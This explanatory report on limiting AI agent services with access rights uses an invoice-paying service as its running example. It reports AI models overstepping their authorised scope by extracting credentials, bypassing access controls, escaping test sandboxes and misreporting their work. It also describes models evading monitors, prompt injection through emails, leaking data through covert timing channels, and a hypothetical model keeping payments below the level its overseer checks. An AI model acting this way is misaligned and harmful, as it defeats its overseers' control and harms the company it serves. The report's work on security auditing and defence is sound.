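| AISI's simulation | Completed attacks outside the scope | 29.2% of runs | 6.3% of runs |
| OpenAI's simulated internal tasks | Flags for serious misbehaviour | 0.06 per 100 tasks | 0.13 per 100 tasks |
| AISI's July tests | Runs with any unauthorised action | No figure | 1 of 35 runs |

Sol's figure ranges from about one in 740 tasks to one in 16 runs. The tests counted different events in very different settings. AISI drew on past incidents to study a failure it already knew about, while OpenAI used everyday programming work. Astra can therefore do worse than Sol in AISI's tests and better in OpenAI's without either organisation having made a mistake.

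OpenAI's count includes only the misbehaviour its monitors detected. The company acknowledges that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that models of its class could evade monitoring when testers instruct them to. Flags may therefore have fallen partly because the monitors missed more cases. If Astra misbehaved as often as Sol, the monitors must have caught its cases less than half as often as Sol's (34 divided by 73 is 0.47). That is possible, but OpenAI's published results do not show that it happened.

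The flagged cases show how much damage a model can do with rights left within its reach. In one, Astra extracted a service's credential and used it to read Slack messages. In another, it bypassed an application's access controls and created users directly in the database. Astra had a lower total than Sol but searched for credentials more often.

A rate of one in 1,600 tasks, roughly Astra's figure, would still matter to a busy service. At that rate, a service that pays 50 invoices a day would have about one serious case a month. But there is no particular reason to expect a rate from programming tasks to apply to invoices, and a well-built invoice service, with only three tools, has far fewer ways to go wrong.

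### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, or for telling users accurately what work it had done. In testing, it sometimes carried on without asking for permission and used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

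Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes a trade-off behind the decision. The new model was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within the permitted scope. Yang and colleagues' results fit this account, since GPT-5.2 rarely chose a broad tool until a narrow one had failed.

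OpenAI's statement is unusually direct evidence, because companies have a commercial reason to play down such faults. But it included no failure rates, so outsiders cannot tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or compare it with GPT-6 Astra. By December, AISI was testing a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Tests with more access than the testers intended

Several organisations found in 2026 that a system under test had more access than they had declared. The records of the service's rights were wrong in these cases, unlike cases where a token's declared rights are too broad.

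- Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. According to Help Net Security, a misconfiguration had left an outside testing environment connected to the internet.
- On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI reached a public chatbot although the company had meant it to work offline. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.
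- In December, AISI reported that a setup error had given two models more access to a simulated company network than it intended. As Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, notes, they started further inside the network than the researchers had planned. The internet was off throughout.

These organisations employ containment specialists and still got the boundary wrong, so a company that runs an invoice service is unlikely to do better by default. Its mistakes would also be hard to spot, because a firewall rule that admits too many addresses causes no visible fault. The same is true of the unneeded permissions in AgentBound's generated manifests.

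### Missing cases and missing totals

Incident reports can't show how often AI services stay within their task, because they rarely include uneventful runs. AISI's July report is an exception. AISI says that the overwhelming majority of the 122 runs went as intended, and that there was no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. It cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings. Its tests gave models difficult security problems, open internet access and no classifiers, conditions that few companies would choose for an AI service that pays suppliers.

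The number of unreported cases is also unknown. For a case to be reported, someone has to notice that a service has exceeded its task, recognise why, and decide to tell others. In AISI's case, the behaviour began on 25 July, and an alert about unusual data traffic came on 28 July. AISI has since begun to check its past tests for missed cases. OpenAI is doing a similar review and, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), has said that it may find more incidents.

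Both organisations can search their old tests because they keep detailed records of what their models did. A company that doesn't record its service's tool calls can't do the same. If its invoice service once exported the whole ledger after a failed lookup, then paid every bill correctly, the company would have no reason to suspect the export.

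## How can an auditor check that a newly built service is bounded?

Suppose the company starts generating its AI services with an automated pipeline built around a coding model. A manager describes the invoice job in a paragraph, and the pipeline produces the service's code, its permission manifest and the policy for its enforcement point. Before the service gets access to the bank account, an auditor has to confirm that it can do no more than the job requires. Watching it work well for a week isn't enough, because rights it never uses won't show up in its behavior.

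The check has five steps.

1. **List the rights the service holds.** The auditor should get this list from the bank, the mail provider and the operating system, which grant the rights. The manifest shows only what the pipeline meant to request, and Anthropic and AISI both found in 2026 that systems under test had more access than their records showed.
2. **Work out what those rights reach**, including effects the service can cause through other programs.
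3. **Compare the result with the task.** Someone should write down what the task needs before looking at the manifest, since it is easy to nod through a list of plausible permissions.
4. **Test the refusals** by sending forbidden calls straight to the enforcement point, without waiting for a model to produce them.
5. **Repeat the check** whenever the pipeline rebuilds the service or someone changes a system it connects to.

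In the fourth step, the auditor tests the payment object by trying a supplier number that isn't on the list, a payment one penny over the ceiling, a negative amount, the value "not a number", and an ordinary payment after the finance manager has switched the object off. Suresh and Gao ran tests of this kind on AgentCap, which rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated rights or reuse them in an unrelated session. Tests cover only the calls that somebody thought of, so the second step has to cover the rest. How hard that is depends on whether the service's rights can change.

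### Why no procedure works for every system

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could tell if someone might ever gain a particular right. They represented a system as a table of rights, like Lampson's access matrix, and a fixed set of commands that change it. Each command checks that the table contains certain rights, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys programs and files. For example, one command might let the owner of a file give another program the right to read it.

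A right leaks if some sequence of commands could put it in a cell of the table that lacked it. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every starting table, whether a given right could leak. Their proof makes the table imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. A chain of programs, each owning the next, represents the machine's memory, and the rights in the cells represent the symbols in it. Each command carries out one step of the computation. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state, and mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict this for every machine.

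An auditor can still prove that one particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues wrote that their result "should not dampen the spirits" of people who verify operating systems, because it only means that they must work on individual or restricted cases. They identified two restricted cases in which an algorithm can decide safety. In the first, each command makes only a single change to the table, but they admitted that such systems are not very realistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later reported an error in the paper's proof of how hard the first case is. In the second, no command can create new programs or files, but the algorithm would probably need time that grows exponentially with the size of the table.

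They also explained that the auditor should first remove everyone who is trusted not to hand out rights. The finance manager can give anyone the right to make payments, so a test that includes the finance manager will always find a leak. For the invoice service, the auditor should leave out the finance manager and the set-up program but keep the host, because a misled model could make the host request anything.

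*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves a similar result for AI agents that write and run their own programs. It describes an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. To know whether the agent is safe, an auditor would have to predict whether the first program ever finishes, which no algorithm can do in general. Limits on memory and running time make the question decidable, but still too hard to answer in practice. Franco and Gershenson conclude that guardrails and lists of allowed tools can give only imperfect safety.

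That conclusion is a strong reason not to give a service a command line, but it matters much less for an invoice service whose model can only fill in the arguments of three fixed tools. It also concerns whether a program will behave dangerously, while the auditor has the easier question of which resources the program could touch. For example, a program with no route to the bank cannot pay anyone, whatever it computes.

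### Simpler systems that an algorithm can check

The take-grant model replaces the free choice of commands with four fixed rules. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) describes it as a response to the 1976 result. A program with the "take" right over another can copy any right the other holds. A program with the "grant" right over another can give the other any right it holds. Programs can also create new programs or files, and give up rights. Under these rules, an algorithm can decide whether a program could ever obtain a given right, in time proportional to the size of the system. Roughly, it looks for a chain of take and grant rights that connects the program to something that already holds the right.

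Such a chain can carry rights in both directions if the programs cooperate. For example, if the host has the take right over a helper that has no rights over the host, the helper can still obtain the host's right to make payments.

1. The helper creates an empty file and holds both take and grant rights over it.
2. The host takes the grant right over the file from the helper.
3. The host grants the file the right to make payments.
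4. The helper takes that right from the file.

An auditor who assumed that rights could flow only from the helper to the host would miss this. Snyder also showed how to calculate the smallest number of programs that must cooperate for a right to move, which here is two. Auditors can use this number to set priorities, since a leak that needs only the host, which an attacker might steer through the model, is more urgent than one that needs three separately run programs to misbehave.

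The model is crude because, in it, a program with the grant right can pass on everything it holds. The model can't represent a host giving a helper one PDF file and nothing else, so a check based on it may report leaks that a real system would prevent.

The invoice service can be simpler still. If the set-up program gives the host three references, and no tool creates references or passes them on, then the table of rights never changes and no right can leak. The auditor only has to work out what those three fixed rights make possible. The service cannot pick up a new tool halfway through a job, but this matters little because it does the same work every night.

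### Calculating what the invoice service can reach

A list of rights shows the service's permissions but not its whole authority. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* adds rules for information that reaches people who never gain a right to it. One of these rules covers the leak in which the host reads the ledger and writes the payment reference, which suppliers can read.

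The auditor can write the service's possible effects as rules, listing what each effect needs and what it gives.

| Needs | Gives |
|---|---|
| Call the mail reader | Read supplier mail |
| Call the ledger lookup | Read any ledger entry |
| Call the payment tool | Pay listed suppliers up to the ceiling |
| Call the payment tool | Write a reference that suppliers can read |
| Read any ledger entry, and write a reference that suppliers can read | Show the ledger to suppliers |

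A few lines of Python then apply the rules until nothing new appears.

```python
def reach(start, rules):
    held = set(start)
    while True:
        new = {gain for needs, gain in rules if needs <= held} - held
        if not new:
            return held
        held |= new
```

The expression `needs <= held` is true when the service already has everything the rule requires. The calculation starts with the right to call each of the three tools. The first pass adds four effects, the second adds the ability to show the ledger to suppliers, and the third adds nothing, so the calculation stops.

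The auditor then compares the result with the task and finds that the service has more access than it needs. It can reveal ledger entries to suppliers, who don't need them, and it can read the whole ledger, although a night's invoices might need only fifty entries. The company can fix the first problem by having the enforcement point fill in the payment reference itself, and the second by having it cap the number of lookups.

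Suppose the pipeline also gave the service a tool for editing the company's settings file, which lists the connections each service may use. The tool may have a harmless purpose, such as letting the service add a second supplier mailbox. The auditor would then need at least four more rules.

| Needs | Gives |
|---|---|
| Edit the settings | Use the bank account directly |
| Edit the settings | Read payroll |
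| Use the bank account directly | Pay anyone any amount |
| Read payroll, and write a reference that suppliers can read | Show payroll to suppliers |

Together with the original payment tool, this addition raises the number of effects from five to nine. The supplier list and the ceiling no longer limit the service, because it can bypass the payment object that enforces them. Four rules are also too few, since the auditor should add one for every connection the settings file can grant. If the service could use the settings to create other services that can also edit settings, the table of rights would no longer be fixed, and the auditor might face the general problem that Harrison and colleagues proved undecidable. The simplest remedy is to remove the settings tool and have a person change the settings between runs.

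The result is only as accurate as the rules. If the auditor forgets that suppliers can read the payment reference, the calculated reach will be too small, and nothing in the result will reveal the error. Bishop calls an abstract model "safe" if no forbidden transfer is possible in it, and a real system "secure" only if it also implements that model correctly. The calculation covers only the model, so the auditor still has to read the payment object's code and test that it refuses the requests it should.

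### Rights that are harmful only together

AgentCap includes an analyser that checks a policy before anyone uses it. It checks every pair of rights to see whether the policy lets a session hold both. It also looks for sessions that could hold both sensitive data and a channel to the outside, and tests whether each declared workflow can obtain the rights it needs.

| Policy | Rights | Pairs checked | Pairs prohibited | Other results |
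|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 8 | 28 | 6 | No route for leaking sensitive data, but no session could ever obtain the right to delete a customer |
| Banking | 11 | 55 | 9 | No route for leaking data, and all six workflows possible |

The service could not obtain the right to delete a customer because the policy's rules contradicted each other. It had to hold certain other rights first, but the rules on combinations prevented this. Suresh and Gao had made a similar mistake in the banking policy and corrected it before producing the results above. A fault like this only blocks legitimate work, but it is worth finding early because a pipeline that repairs its own policy after the deletion fails may remove a useful prohibition.

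Checking pairs of rights can miss a danger that needs three. Many companies pay for goods only when a purchase order, a delivery record and an invoice all agree. A service that can create all three records can make the company pay for goods that never existed, while a service that can create only two still needs a person to create the third. Each pair is acceptable, so an analyser that checks only pairs will not flag a service that holds all three rights. The `reach` function catches the problem if the auditor writes a rule for the combination of all three.

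AgentCap's policy language accepts a ban on combining three groups of rights, but the software turns it into separate bans on each pair. A ban written to protect the three records would therefore also stop a service from both creating an order and entering an invoice, which might be its job. The analyser reports the largest set of rights a session can hold at once, so a careful reader could check there whether it includes all three.

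*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) shows in general that two systems that cannot cause a forbidden outcome separately may be able to cause it by combining their rights, and that a diagram in which each arrow has only one starting point cannot represent this. Spera found that 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from public benchmarks contained a step that needed several things at once. Most of these steps were ordinary, such as choosing a travel package after getting both flight and hotel prices, so the figure shows that joint conditions are common but not that dangerous ones are. Spera works for a company that has filed a patent application on the method, and acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old.

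Finding every dangerous combination is slow for large systems, but AI services with few rights are easy to check. Eleven rights have only 2,048 possible combinations, so a computer can run the reachability calculation on all of them in well under a second.

### Services that approve access for others

A service may hold no sensitive rights and still decide who gets them. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that permission reviews tend to miss this, and proposes "least autonomy" as a wider standard. Under this standard, the auditor counts the service's own rights and those of every service it can influence. One service can influence another if it writes something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel treats influence through messages as running both ways, since even a reply to a delegated task could contain a prompt injection.

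In one of Parisel's examples, a service requesting access to a resource writes the evidence that an approving service reads before deciding, so it can influence the decision about its own access. The invoice service would be in the same position if a second service approved new suppliers after reading the invoice service's notes. An attacker's email could lead the invoice service to write a favourable note, and the second service would then add the attacker to the supplier list. The invoice service could then pay the attacker, although its own list of rights would not include adding suppliers.

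The auditor can add a rule that any service with the right to write notes can get a new name onto the supplier list. This rule is cautious, because the approving service might reject the note, but the auditor can't rely on that when the approving service is a language model that an email could mislead.

Parisel's method scores each link between services by how sensitive their resources are and how far apart those resources are in the company's structure, then drops links that score below a threshold the company chooses. In the worked example, it dropped a real link from the approving service back to the requesting service because the link scored 0.014 against a threshold of 0.219. A company with a handful of services has little reason to drop any links. Parisel illustrates the method on an invented company, so there is no evidence yet of how many false alarms it would raise in a real one.

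Because services affect one another, the auditor has to repeat the check when a neighbouring service changes, even if the invoice service itself hasn't changed. If a rebuild only removes rights and every rule stays the same, the earlier bound still holds, because removing a right can never enlarge the result of the calculation. To make sure nobody skips the check, the company can issue credentials only to the exact version of the code, manifest and policy that the auditor approved.

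### Checking the order of events

The reachability calculation ignores order and repetition, so it would treat paying an invoice twice the same as paying it once. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check rules about sequences of calls.

One example is an assistant that can list calendar events, change them and send email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at a time that clashes with a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues. No attacker is involved, and the assistant has permission to make each call.

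Doshi and colleagues start by listing the people a service affects and what each could lose, then work back to the behaviour that would cause the loss. They turn each finding into an exact rule. In their calendar example, an email must leave out anything private to the people receiving it, and each change to an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee. They then describe the tools, messages and rules in Alloy, a language for modelling systems. Alloy's analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length for one that breaks a rule.

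Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private details. With them, it found none and confirmed that the assistant could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. An auditor needs that second result because a policy that refuses every call would also pass a search for leaks.

For the invoice service, such a search could look for any sequence that pays the same invoice twice, such as a payment, a crash and a retry. It would not cover sequences longer than the chosen limit, and it would analyse a description of the service, not the running code. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software to enforce their rules on a working agent, and they rely on labels that mark which data is private and which tools can send it outside. They consider these labels trustworthy for a company's own tools, but leave open how to trust labels on tools from strangers.

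The choice of rules also affects whether software can analyse a policy. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that if a policy can use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can always tell whether the policy would ever refuse anything. If counters can only go up, an algorithm can always answer this question, and the policy can still express many useful rules, such as a cap for each recipient or a ban on sending after someone revokes access. A payment ceiling fits this restriction if the policy counts the total paid, but not if refunds raise the ceiling again, so a company that wants automatic checks should handle refunds separately.

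### When the same model wrote the service, its manifest and its tests

In the company's pipeline, one coding model may have written the code, the policy and the tests that the auditor is comparing. Suppose it misread the manager's paragraph to mean that the service should pay whichever account an invoice names. The code pays that account, the policy allows it, and the tests confirm that the payment goes through. All three agree only because they share the same mistake. An attacker could produce the same agreement on purpose, for example by hiding instructions in library documentation that the model reads during the build.

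There seems to be no direct study of how often this happens. Suresh and Gao come closest, stating that their analyser and audit records "cannot compensate for" a policy that grants too much or trusts the wrong source. The analyser can detect rules that contradict each other but, like manifest generators, it has no independent record of what the manager wanted.

The bank's record of what a token permits doesn't depend on who wrote the service, and neither does the result of `reach` once the auditor has the right rules. But the reachability rules are much less useful for an audit if the coding model also wrote them, because it could leave out the same route that it overlooked in the code.

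The company can restore some of the audit's independence by having the manager write a short list, before the pipeline runs, of effects that must never be possible, such as paying someone who isn't on file or reading payroll. The auditor checks the calculation's result against that list and writes a test for each item to confirm that the service refuses it. This takes a few minutes and doesn't involve the coding model.

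The auditor can also check the tests by breaking the service on purpose. If someone deletes the line that enforces the payment limit and every test still passes, the tests don't cover that limit. This works no matter who wrote the tests, but it can't reveal a rule that is missing from both the code and the tests.

A second model could review the first one's work, as in AgentBound's manifest generator. It may catch careless errors, but two models from the same developer could easily misread a paragraph in the same way.

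The most effective change is to have the pipeline write less code. The company can keep one payment object that its own engineers wrote and tested, and let the pipeline set only the supplier list and the ceiling. The auditor then checks those two settings after each rebuild instead of a new program.

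## When can access rights replace trust in the model?

An auditor who has checked the payment object's supplier list and ceiling knows the maximum the invoice service can pay out in one run. That maximum holds for any output the model might produce, so it remains correct if the company switches to a newer model. Tests of the old model's behaviour would be much weaker evidence about the new one.

### A credential the service never receives

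Noyan's main argument for limiting each task's rights is similar. If the company never issues a credential, the model cannot misuse it, however well the model reasons or evades its monitors. Noyan therefore expects the protection to last as models become more capable. Monitoring software gives no such assurance, because an attacker needs only one wording that gets past it.

Noyan also argues that the classifier that chooses the access rights need not improve whenever the model does, because it reads the user's typed request and does not judge the model's work. By contrast, AI control researchers often plan to supervise a strong model with a weaker one they trust, and they worry about the gap between the two. Noyan's claim is plausible for a request like "settle invoice 118". It is less plausible if people give more capable services vaguer and longer jobs, such as "sort out what we owe our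 suppliers", because the rights for such a job depend on what the service finds along the way, a problem Noyan has not solved.

*Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, 2017) argues that, to the extent that a mathematical proof of software security such as seL4's holds, it holds however intelligent the attacker is. Drexler's argument that a component cannot pass on information it never received likewise does not depend on the component's intelligence.

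These arguments rest on logic, and no experiment has tested them on successive generations of models. Noyan tested only harmless, synthetic requests. The logic is sound, but it covers only what the service can do with its own rights. A credential that the company withholds from the service usually still exists elsewhere. The finance manager can add a supplier to the list, and other programs run under other logins. If the service can get the manager or one of those programs to act for it, its authority extends beyond its permissions.

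### Harm within the permitted task

A service can also do damage with the rights it is meant to have. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program, which he called a service. Even if the customer blocks all unauthorised access, the service may not perform as advertised, or it may leak the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson knew of no general technical remedy for bad performance short of certifying the program, but he noted that the customer at least has the wrong output as evidence, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

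Nobody can certify a large language model in that sense, but a wrong payment appears on the bank statement. The harm depends on how large the payment can be and how soon someone reads the statement.

A more capable model can do more harm with the same rights. Suppose the payment object allows payments to any listed supplier up to £20,000 a night, and an attacker controls supplier 17. Three hypothetical models might respond to the attacker's emails as follows.

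- A weak model muddles the instructions and pays supplier 17 £400.
- A better model follows them and pays the full £20,000, which the finance manager notices the next morning.
- A still abler model learns from old emails that the finance manager looks only at payments above £1,000. It makes forty payments of £500 a night, with references copied from genuine invoices. The month-end check finds them after 20 nights, when the company has lost £400,000.

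The limit was £20,000 a night in all three cases. The model's ability determined how close the loss came to that limit and how long it went on. The company should therefore set the limit by the loss it could bear, not by how the service has behaved so far. AISI's simulation showed a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra completed out-of-scope attacks far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, although that difference may reflect the models' dispositions as well as their abilities.

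The ceiling also determines how much trust the company still needs. If W is the most the service can lose in one run, and p is the chance that a run goes wrong, the expected loss per run is at most p × W. If the company accepts an expected loss of £20 a run, it is enough for p to be no more than £20/W. Testers need about 3/p runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the chance of a bad run is below p.

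| Most the service can lose in one run | Highest acceptable chance of a bad run | Clean test runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| £2,000,000, the whole balance | 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| £20,000, to listed suppliers | 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 |
| £20 | Any | None |

If the ceiling is one hundredth the size, the company needs one hundredth as much evidence. In the last row, access rights replace trust, because even a model that failed every night would cost no more than the company accepts. The figure of 3,000 is optimistic because it holds only if the tests resemble what attackers will send, and attackers adapt.

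The company can reduce W without lowering the ceiling by having ordinary code take the payee and the amount from an open ledger entry. If the ledger is right, the worst outcome is then that a genuine bill is paid early, late or not at all.

### Tools too broad to list

The calculation of W works only if someone can say what the tools might do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote a playbook for governments on loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They distinguish a system's affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, from its permissions, the authorisations to use them. For example, a system might be able to reach a social media site and read the posts but lack permission to publish one.

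For each affordance, Stix and colleagues recommend asking whether the task needs it and then considering every action it could enable. An engineer can do that for a payment tool in an afternoon, but nobody can do it for a command line, because its uses range from listing a folder to rewriting a program or searching the company's network for weaknesses. They point out that a system with permission to run any code can do so without its overseer's knowledge, so in practice no person remains in the loop. Their other examples include a tool for creating cloud accounts and managing credentials, which a system could use to give itself more computing power or wider access rights.

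A company can still limit what a model does with a command line by restricting the resources the commands can reach. If the service runs in a container with one folder and no network, any command the model issues can directly change only that folder, however capable the model is.

Confining a coding service to a container with access to one folder protects the company less than it appears to when the folder holds software. The company intends to run the code, perhaps on a server that can read the customer database, and the code will then have the server's access rights, which the service never had. A reviewer would catch the obvious flaws a weak model might leave, but a more capable model could leave a flaw that reviewers miss, either by mistake or because an attacker had steered it. The container protects the company's other files while the service works, but the company still has to check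 the code or trust the model that wrote it.

### When a person acts on the output

A service that sends messages to the finance manager may be able to persuade the manager to use access rights that the service lacks. For example, it can recommend a supplier to the manager even though it has no right to add one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a superintelligent system on secure hardware, able to communicate only by text, might persuade its guards to let it out. Peterson and colleagues could not rule this out in 2017, but they found that degree of gullibility implausible and suggested experiments.

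*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence so far on how persuasive AI-written text can be. It covers four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with either a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

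The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since top performers in every group except the random workers could win up to £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI system and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

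| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group | How much further AI shifted opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 of the best workers from a four-round tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

No individual persuader did better than the AI systems after chance was taken into account. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a person. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

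Hackenburg and colleagues traced the advantage to the amount of information the systems could supply. In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second. The researchers then held an AI system to about 51 words a reply and made it wait about 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way.

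The participants were discussing public policy and had no duty to resist, so the results do not show that an AI service could talk a finance manager into approving a fraud. The researchers had also instructed the systems to persuade, so the study measures the systems' ability to persuade and not their tendency to try. But the results do weaken the argument that people are too hard to persuade for the text channel to matter. Anthropic's finding that most of its testers approved a planted dangerous command, with no persuasion at all, weakens it too.

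An enforcement point can limit text as well as payments. It could impose the limits on length and speed that removed the AI's lead, though the restricted system still persuaded as well as a coached champion. Removing free text is safer. The invoice service's nightly report could consist of an invoice number, an amount and a reason chosen from a list of ten, so that the model could not use prose to persuade. Ordinary code would fetch the purchase order that the finance manager checks. A fixed format does not help when the product is prose, as it is for a service that gives advice.

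### Leaks through permitted behaviour

Lampson was mainly concerned with services that leak information. He called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and he sorted the ways information can leave a confined program into three kinds.

- Storage channels are places that the service can write to and its owner can read, such as a temporary file.
- Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, which the owner has to see and whose figures could encode the customer's data.
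- Covert channels are side effects that nobody intended to carry information, such as how heavily the service loads the computer.

One of his examples requires only the right to open files. Many systems refuse to open a file that another program has open. The service opens a file to signal a 1 and leaves it closed to signal a 0, and a program belonging to the owner reads the signal by trying to open the same file. Two more files work as clocks, one to show that a bit is ready and the other to show that it has arrived. The two programs can pass any message this way, one bit at a time, without either reading anything the other has written. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a later study, describes such a channel as typically a side effect of trusted software working properly, so there is often no bug to fix.

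Total isolation would stop the leaks, but Lampson considered it impractical because even a request to the operating system can carry a signal. He proposed instead that the customer determine all inputs to the service's legitimate and covert channels, a rule he called masking. Where masking is too difficult, the customer can limit how much information the channels carry and accept a small leak.

The invoice service can leak information through the timing of its payments. Suppose the service runs for eight hours each night, and supplier 17 can see the minute at which its payment arrives. A misled model could choose any of 480 minutes, so each payment can convey log₂ 480, or about 8.9 bits. A nine-digit account balance takes about 30 bits, so four payments would reveal it. If the enforcement point releases payments only on the hour, the model has eight times to choose from, so each payment can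 convey 3 bits and the same leak takes ten payments. If the enforcement point releases every payment at six in the morning, the timing conveys nothing, although whether a payment arrives can still convey one bit.

A more capable model could use all 3 bits more reliably, but it could not exceed that limit. Whether 3 bits a night matters depends on the secret. Leaking a whole ledger this way would take centuries, but leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key would take 86 nights, which is a reason to keep keys out of the model's input altogether.

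All of these limits assume that the enforcement itself has no flaw that an abler model could find and use.

### What to combine with access rights

Peterson and colleagues treat limits on actions as one of six ways to make an agent's decisions serve the person who gave it the task. They draw the six from economics and computer security and intend them for both people and software. The table applies them to the invoice service.

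| Technique | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| Select the agent | Choose a model that has resisted hostile invoices in tests |
| Inspect its internals | Read the code around the model, though not yet the model itself in any comparable way |
| Allow only certain actions | Use the supplier list, the ceiling and short-lived tokens |
| Explain the request | Write clear instructions and tool descriptions |
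| Reward cooperation | Very little once the model is in use |
| Monitor the effects | Compare the bank statement with the ledger, and replace the model if it fails |

They argue that limits on actions miss some differences between harmful and harmless behaviour, for example when the agent gains by misbehaving, and that each technique should cover weaknesses in the others. A clerk knows that the company can sue or dismiss them for dishonesty, but whether a model would respond to incentives while it works is an open question, as Parkinson and colleagues admitted about their budget for rights. Selection and explanation both depend on the model's disposition, and a single injected email can undermine both. An AI service therefore has to rely more on limits on actions and checks on effects than an employer does.

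Stix and colleagues recommend limits on permissions and affordances because researchers do not agree on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level those abilities become dangerous. A government or company can restrict what a system may access without waiting for researchers to agree. Stix and colleagues would rule out a few uses entirely, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the safeguards.

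Stix and colleagues also doubt that the limits on access will last. Narrow rights make a system less useful, so competing firms and states will be tempted to widen them. More advanced systems may persuade or pressure people into granting more access, or get round the limits in ways nobody foresees. The researchers expect society eventually to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could obtain, enough access to cause a catastrophe if it malfunctioned. They therefore also want monitoring, testing before release and emergency plans. Their argument is theoretical, and they attach no probabilities to it.

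Noyan's work partly answers the worry about competition. Companies have traditionally given employees every right their role might need, because issuing new rights for each task takes up people's time. An AI service's task arrives as text, so software can choose narrow rights immediately, which need not slow the work down. But none of the classifiers Noyan tested met the study's own standard at any setting. Many Claude Code users wrote themselves broad approval rules, which also supports the pessimists.

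Defenders of access rights can fairly say that in such cases people removed the limits, and the limits themselves did not fail. Peterson et al. and Stix et al. can both be right, because a verified kernel may enforce a list of rights perfectly for decades while its owner keeps adding to the list.

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI developers and government institutes, took a middle position in the research agenda that followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They described least privilege as one of the clearest areas of agreement, but did not treat it as a substitute for their nine other principles for managing AI agents, which include constant monitoring, human oversight and a means of stopping the system that it cannot disable. Least privilege comes first in the list because the principles follow the life of a system from design to operation, not because they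 are ranked. The contributors want a service's rights to change with its task, with explicit authorisation for any increase. Developers would limit rights to the task, companies using the service would set the points at which it must ask for more, and cloud providers would supply the isolated environments.

### A test for each kind of task

A company can decide how far to rely on access rights by asking what would happen if an attacker chose every word the model produced.

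1. Write down the worst outcome that the service's rights would allow.
2. Add whatever people and other programs would do because of the output, unless they check it against something the service could not have influenced.
3. Compare the result with the loss the company could accept, and with the worst outcome if the service had no limits.

Access rights can replace trust in the model if the company could accept the worst outcome those rights allow. If it could not, but the rights make that outcome much less severe, the company still needs evidence about the model for the remaining risk. If the worst outcome is about as bad with the limits as without them, the rights add little.

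| Task | Worst outcome within the rights | What access rights achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the figures from one PDF invoice, with no network access | A false figure, which a check against the ledger catches | They suffice |
| Pay open ledger entries, with code filling in the payee and amount | A genuine bill paid early, late or not at all | They suffice, if someone checks for unpaid bills |
| Answer suppliers' emails, with access to each supplier's own account | A false promise in the company's name | They reduce the damage by protecting other suppliers' data |
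| Write software in a sealed folder | A hidden flaw that runs later with wider rights | They reduce the damage while the service works, but not afterwards |
| Approve other services' requests for access | Approval of an attacker's request | They add little, unless code caps what it can approve |
| Advise the directors on buying a competitor | A ruinous purchase on the strength of a convincing report | They add little |

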